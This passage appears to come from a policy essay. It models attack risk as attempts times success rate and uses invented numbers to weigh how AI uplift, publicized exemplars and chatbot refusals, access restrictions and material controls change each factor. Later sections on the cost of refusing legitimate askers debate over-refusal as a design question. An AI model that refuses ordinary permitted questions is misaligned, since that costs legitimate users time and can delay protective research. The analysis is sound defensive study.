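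The model also accounts for alternative ways to complete a step. If an attacker can try two independent ways, each with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 19 percent. An estimate based on only one of them would be too low.

How much AI helps also depends on who uses it. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest that someone with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than a novice, partly because they can ask more precise questions. A state program may gain proportionally less because it starts with more ability, but a small improvement could matter more when specialists with good equipment use it. Chan and colleagues advise against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests, computer tasks and laboratory work. Applying any of these figures to an attack is even less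 reliable.

### Whether the two factors are independent

The example changes one factor while holding the other fixed. But people who learn that an act is feasible may become more willing to attempt it, so instructions could raise both factors.

US agencies have assessed terrorism risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence, which is the same formula with the probability of an attack in place of the number of attempts. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, warned that such methods can misdirect protective spending. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) endorsed the three-part framework but described risk as a "function" of the parts, which does not require treating them as independent.

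Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, explain why attackers differ from natural hazards. Unlike an earthquake, an attacker may choose a city because it is poorly defended. They also describe an attacker who waits until the chance of success is high enough. A patient attacker succeeds more often than an impatient one with the same skills, so the success rate depends partly on how attackers decide when to act.

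*A* × *s* is still correct as long as *s* is the average success rate of the people who make an attempt. But a change in one factor may change the other, and the question is how large that second change would have to be to alter the conclusions.

For the hard act, the result would be stronger if a higher success rate led to more attempts. If attempts rose in proportion to the success rate, instructions would raise them from 200 to 284. There would then be about 20.2 successes, and instructions would have added 10.2 instead of 4.2.

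Any of three other effects could reverse the result for the hard act:

- The exemplar could prove to many people that the act is feasible. It would have to inspire more than 84 attempts, instead of 20, to add more successes than the instructions. At the rate of two further attempts per success that Holden estimated for extortion hijackings, that would take more than 42 publicized successes.
- The exemplar could also teach something. If coverage of it raised the success rate from 5 percent to just over 6.45 percent, the exemplar would add more than the instructions.
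- Instructions could put people off by showing them how hard the act is. At least 46 of the 200 would have to give up before instructions added less than the exemplar, and about 60 before instructions reduced the number of successes.

The tie for the easy act is much easier to break. If the instructions lead even one more person to make an attempt, they add more successes than the exemplar. They also add more if the people the exemplar inspires are less capable than the rest. If those people succeed half as often, the exemplar adds 6 successes instead of 12. Any ranking of the two routes for an easy act is therefore unreliable without evidence about who the extra people are.

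Brown and Cox give an example in which better information reduces the number of attacks. An attacker has two plans, one with a 30 percent chance of success and one with a 60 percent chance. Without further research, he attacks using the better one. If he can find out in advance whether each plan would work, he attacks only when at least one would, which happens 72 percent of the time.

Brown and Cox call this the lowest risk for the defender, because an attack is no longer certain. But every attack now succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60 to 72 percent. Counting attempts would make the information look protective even though it helped the attacker.

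AI can also raise the number of attempts more directly, by doing some of the work. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and found that the main reason for the increase in risk varied. In some, AI mainly improved the chance of success, and in others it mainly increased the number of attackers or the damage. Most of the estimates came from AI models simulating experts, so the results are only illustrative. Still, they are a reason to treat an AI agent that carries out an attack differently from a chatbot that describes one.

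### Which safeguard acts on which route

A safeguard can reduce only the factor it acts on. The table shows the most each kind of safeguard could achieve in the hard-act example.

| Safeguard | What it mainly reduces | Best possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting guidelines | Attempts inspired by an exemplar | Attempts return to 200 |
| Refusals by a chatbot | Success gained from its answers | Success rate returns to 5% |
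| Restricted access to a model | The number of attackers who can use its help | Success rate returns to 5% |
| Control of materials | Success of everyone who needs the material | Success rate falls below 5% |
| Training a chatbot not to encourage harm | Attempts that the chatbot's approval or urging would add | No effect on the exemplar or the instructions |

Reporting guidelines also act slightly on ability, because they ask journalists to leave out the method. Their effect on deaths is still unknown.

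A chatbot's refusals can withhold only the help that an attacker couldn't find elsewhere. They also work only if the system can recognize a harmful request. Chan and colleagues point out that specialized biological models process genetic or protein sequences instead of conversation and cannot detect the user's intent. Training such a model to refuse makes little sense, so its developers have to rely on controls outside the model.

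Restricted access ranges from vetting researchers to keeping a model on the developer's servers. Chan and colleagues consider it the most important layer of protection because it determines whether the others can work. After publishing a model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run it), a developer can no longer monitor the model's use or withdraw access.

Anterola and colleagues represent access with a multiplier, set at 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers. If vetting cut attackers' exposure to a tenth of that level, the 4.2 extra successes in the example would fall to 0.42. Vetting that turns away most of the public doesn't help if the attackers still get through. In the group's rough calculation for cyberattacks, exposure would have to fall to about 1.5 percent of the public level to keep the added harm below a billion dollars a year. That percentage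 rests on their assumptions, but it suggests that modest vetting might not be enough.

A developer could restrict access more finely by varying what a model can do from one request to the next. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that limits how much of a model's internal computation each request can use. A lower setting makes the model less capable, so the developer still has to decide how much usefulness to give up.

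Controlling materials works regardless of where an attacker learned the method. If it halved the success rate of the hard act for everyone, successes with instructions would fall from 14.2 to 7.1. Refusals could not bring the number below 10, which is how many successes would have happened with no instructions at all. In biology, companies that make DNA to order are a natural place for such a control, because an attacker's digital design has to become a physical molecule. Chan and colleagues recommend that these companies check both the customer and the order. Controlling materials is nearly useless against an act that needs only everyday objects.

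Controls on ability may also reduce attempts if people know about them. Brown and Cox suggest that defenders could sometimes deter attackers by revealing credible information about countermeasures, much as hijackings to Cuba became less frequent after Cuba made hijacking a crime.

Training a chatbot not to encourage harm addresses the user's wish to act, but it does not remove news coverage of a famous attacker or stop the chatbot from explaining a method in a neutral tone.

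### When a safeguard targets the wrong route

Suppose the exemplar and the instructions both circulate, and officials respond to the hard act with perfect reporting guidelines. Successes fall from 15.62 to 14.2. If the chatbot were the only source of the instructions, perfect refusals would have reduced successes to 11. Officials who had read only the research on imitation might still choose the guidelines.

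The opposite mistake is to rely on refusals when the act is easy and an exemplar is driving the attempts. If instructions raised the success rate only from 60 to 61 percent, a chatbot that refused every request for them would prevent 2.2 of 134.2 successes, and all 220 people would be as willing to attempt the act as before.

Suppressing instructions can also draw attention to them, as the attempt to ban *Spycatcher* drew attention to that book. Bostrom writes that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. Lewis and colleagues add that a public row over whether information should have been published shows bad actors which approaches experts consider most dangerous, and rewards people who want notoriety.

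The formula shows how much publicity it would take for suppression to backfire. For the hard act, removing the instructions prevents 4.2 successes, and the publicity would have to inspire more than 84 extra attempts to outweigh that. For the easy act, removing them prevents 12 successes, but just over 20 extra attempts would outweigh the benefit. A public campaign against a manual is therefore more likely to backfire when the manual describes something that most people could do anyway.

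A chatbot's refusal carries the same risk on a small scale if it names the most dangerous option. A refusal that does not rank the options avoids this.

### What withholding information costs

Most people who ask about a dangerous subject have no plan to harm anyone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100,000 people ask a chatbot a question and ten of them intend to attempt the hard act. Refusing everyone lowers the success rate of those ten from 7.1 to 5 percent, which prevents 0.21 successes. If the refusal makes each of the other 99,990 people lose an hour finding the answer elsewhere, they lose more than 11 years in total.

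That much lost time is easy to justify if a success could kill thousands of people but not if it would break a window, so the size of *h* matters as much as the uplift. The calculation also counts only lost time, but delaying research can also delay protecting people.

Lewis and colleagues describe such a case. In 2013, scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralize. They withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to make the toxin, and the journal agreed because no treatment existed. But withholding the sequence also severely limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment, and the secrecy made it harder to discover that the danger was smaller than it seemed. When other laboratories later received samples, their results contradicted the original findings, including the finding about antitoxins.

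Publication can help defenders even when the result is alarming. In 2001, Australian researchers published a paper on a modified mouse virus that killed vaccinated mice. The paper showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough against a modified smallpox virus, and it prompted work on drugs. Some experts thought the researchers had helped the field by publishing it. Others thought the paper should never have been published, because it could help someone make smallpox more dangerous.

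Lewis and colleagues propose disclosing information in whatever way most favours good actors over bad ones. One option is to verify who receives the sensitive part, which would have let more laboratories study the toxin without making its sequence public. Chan and colleagues also discuss giving qualified defenders privileged access to the most capable AI models. Vetting shifts the burden onto people who can't easily prove their purpose, such as a student or a researcher without a well-known institution. A developer that measures only how many attackers it keeps out will not notice them.
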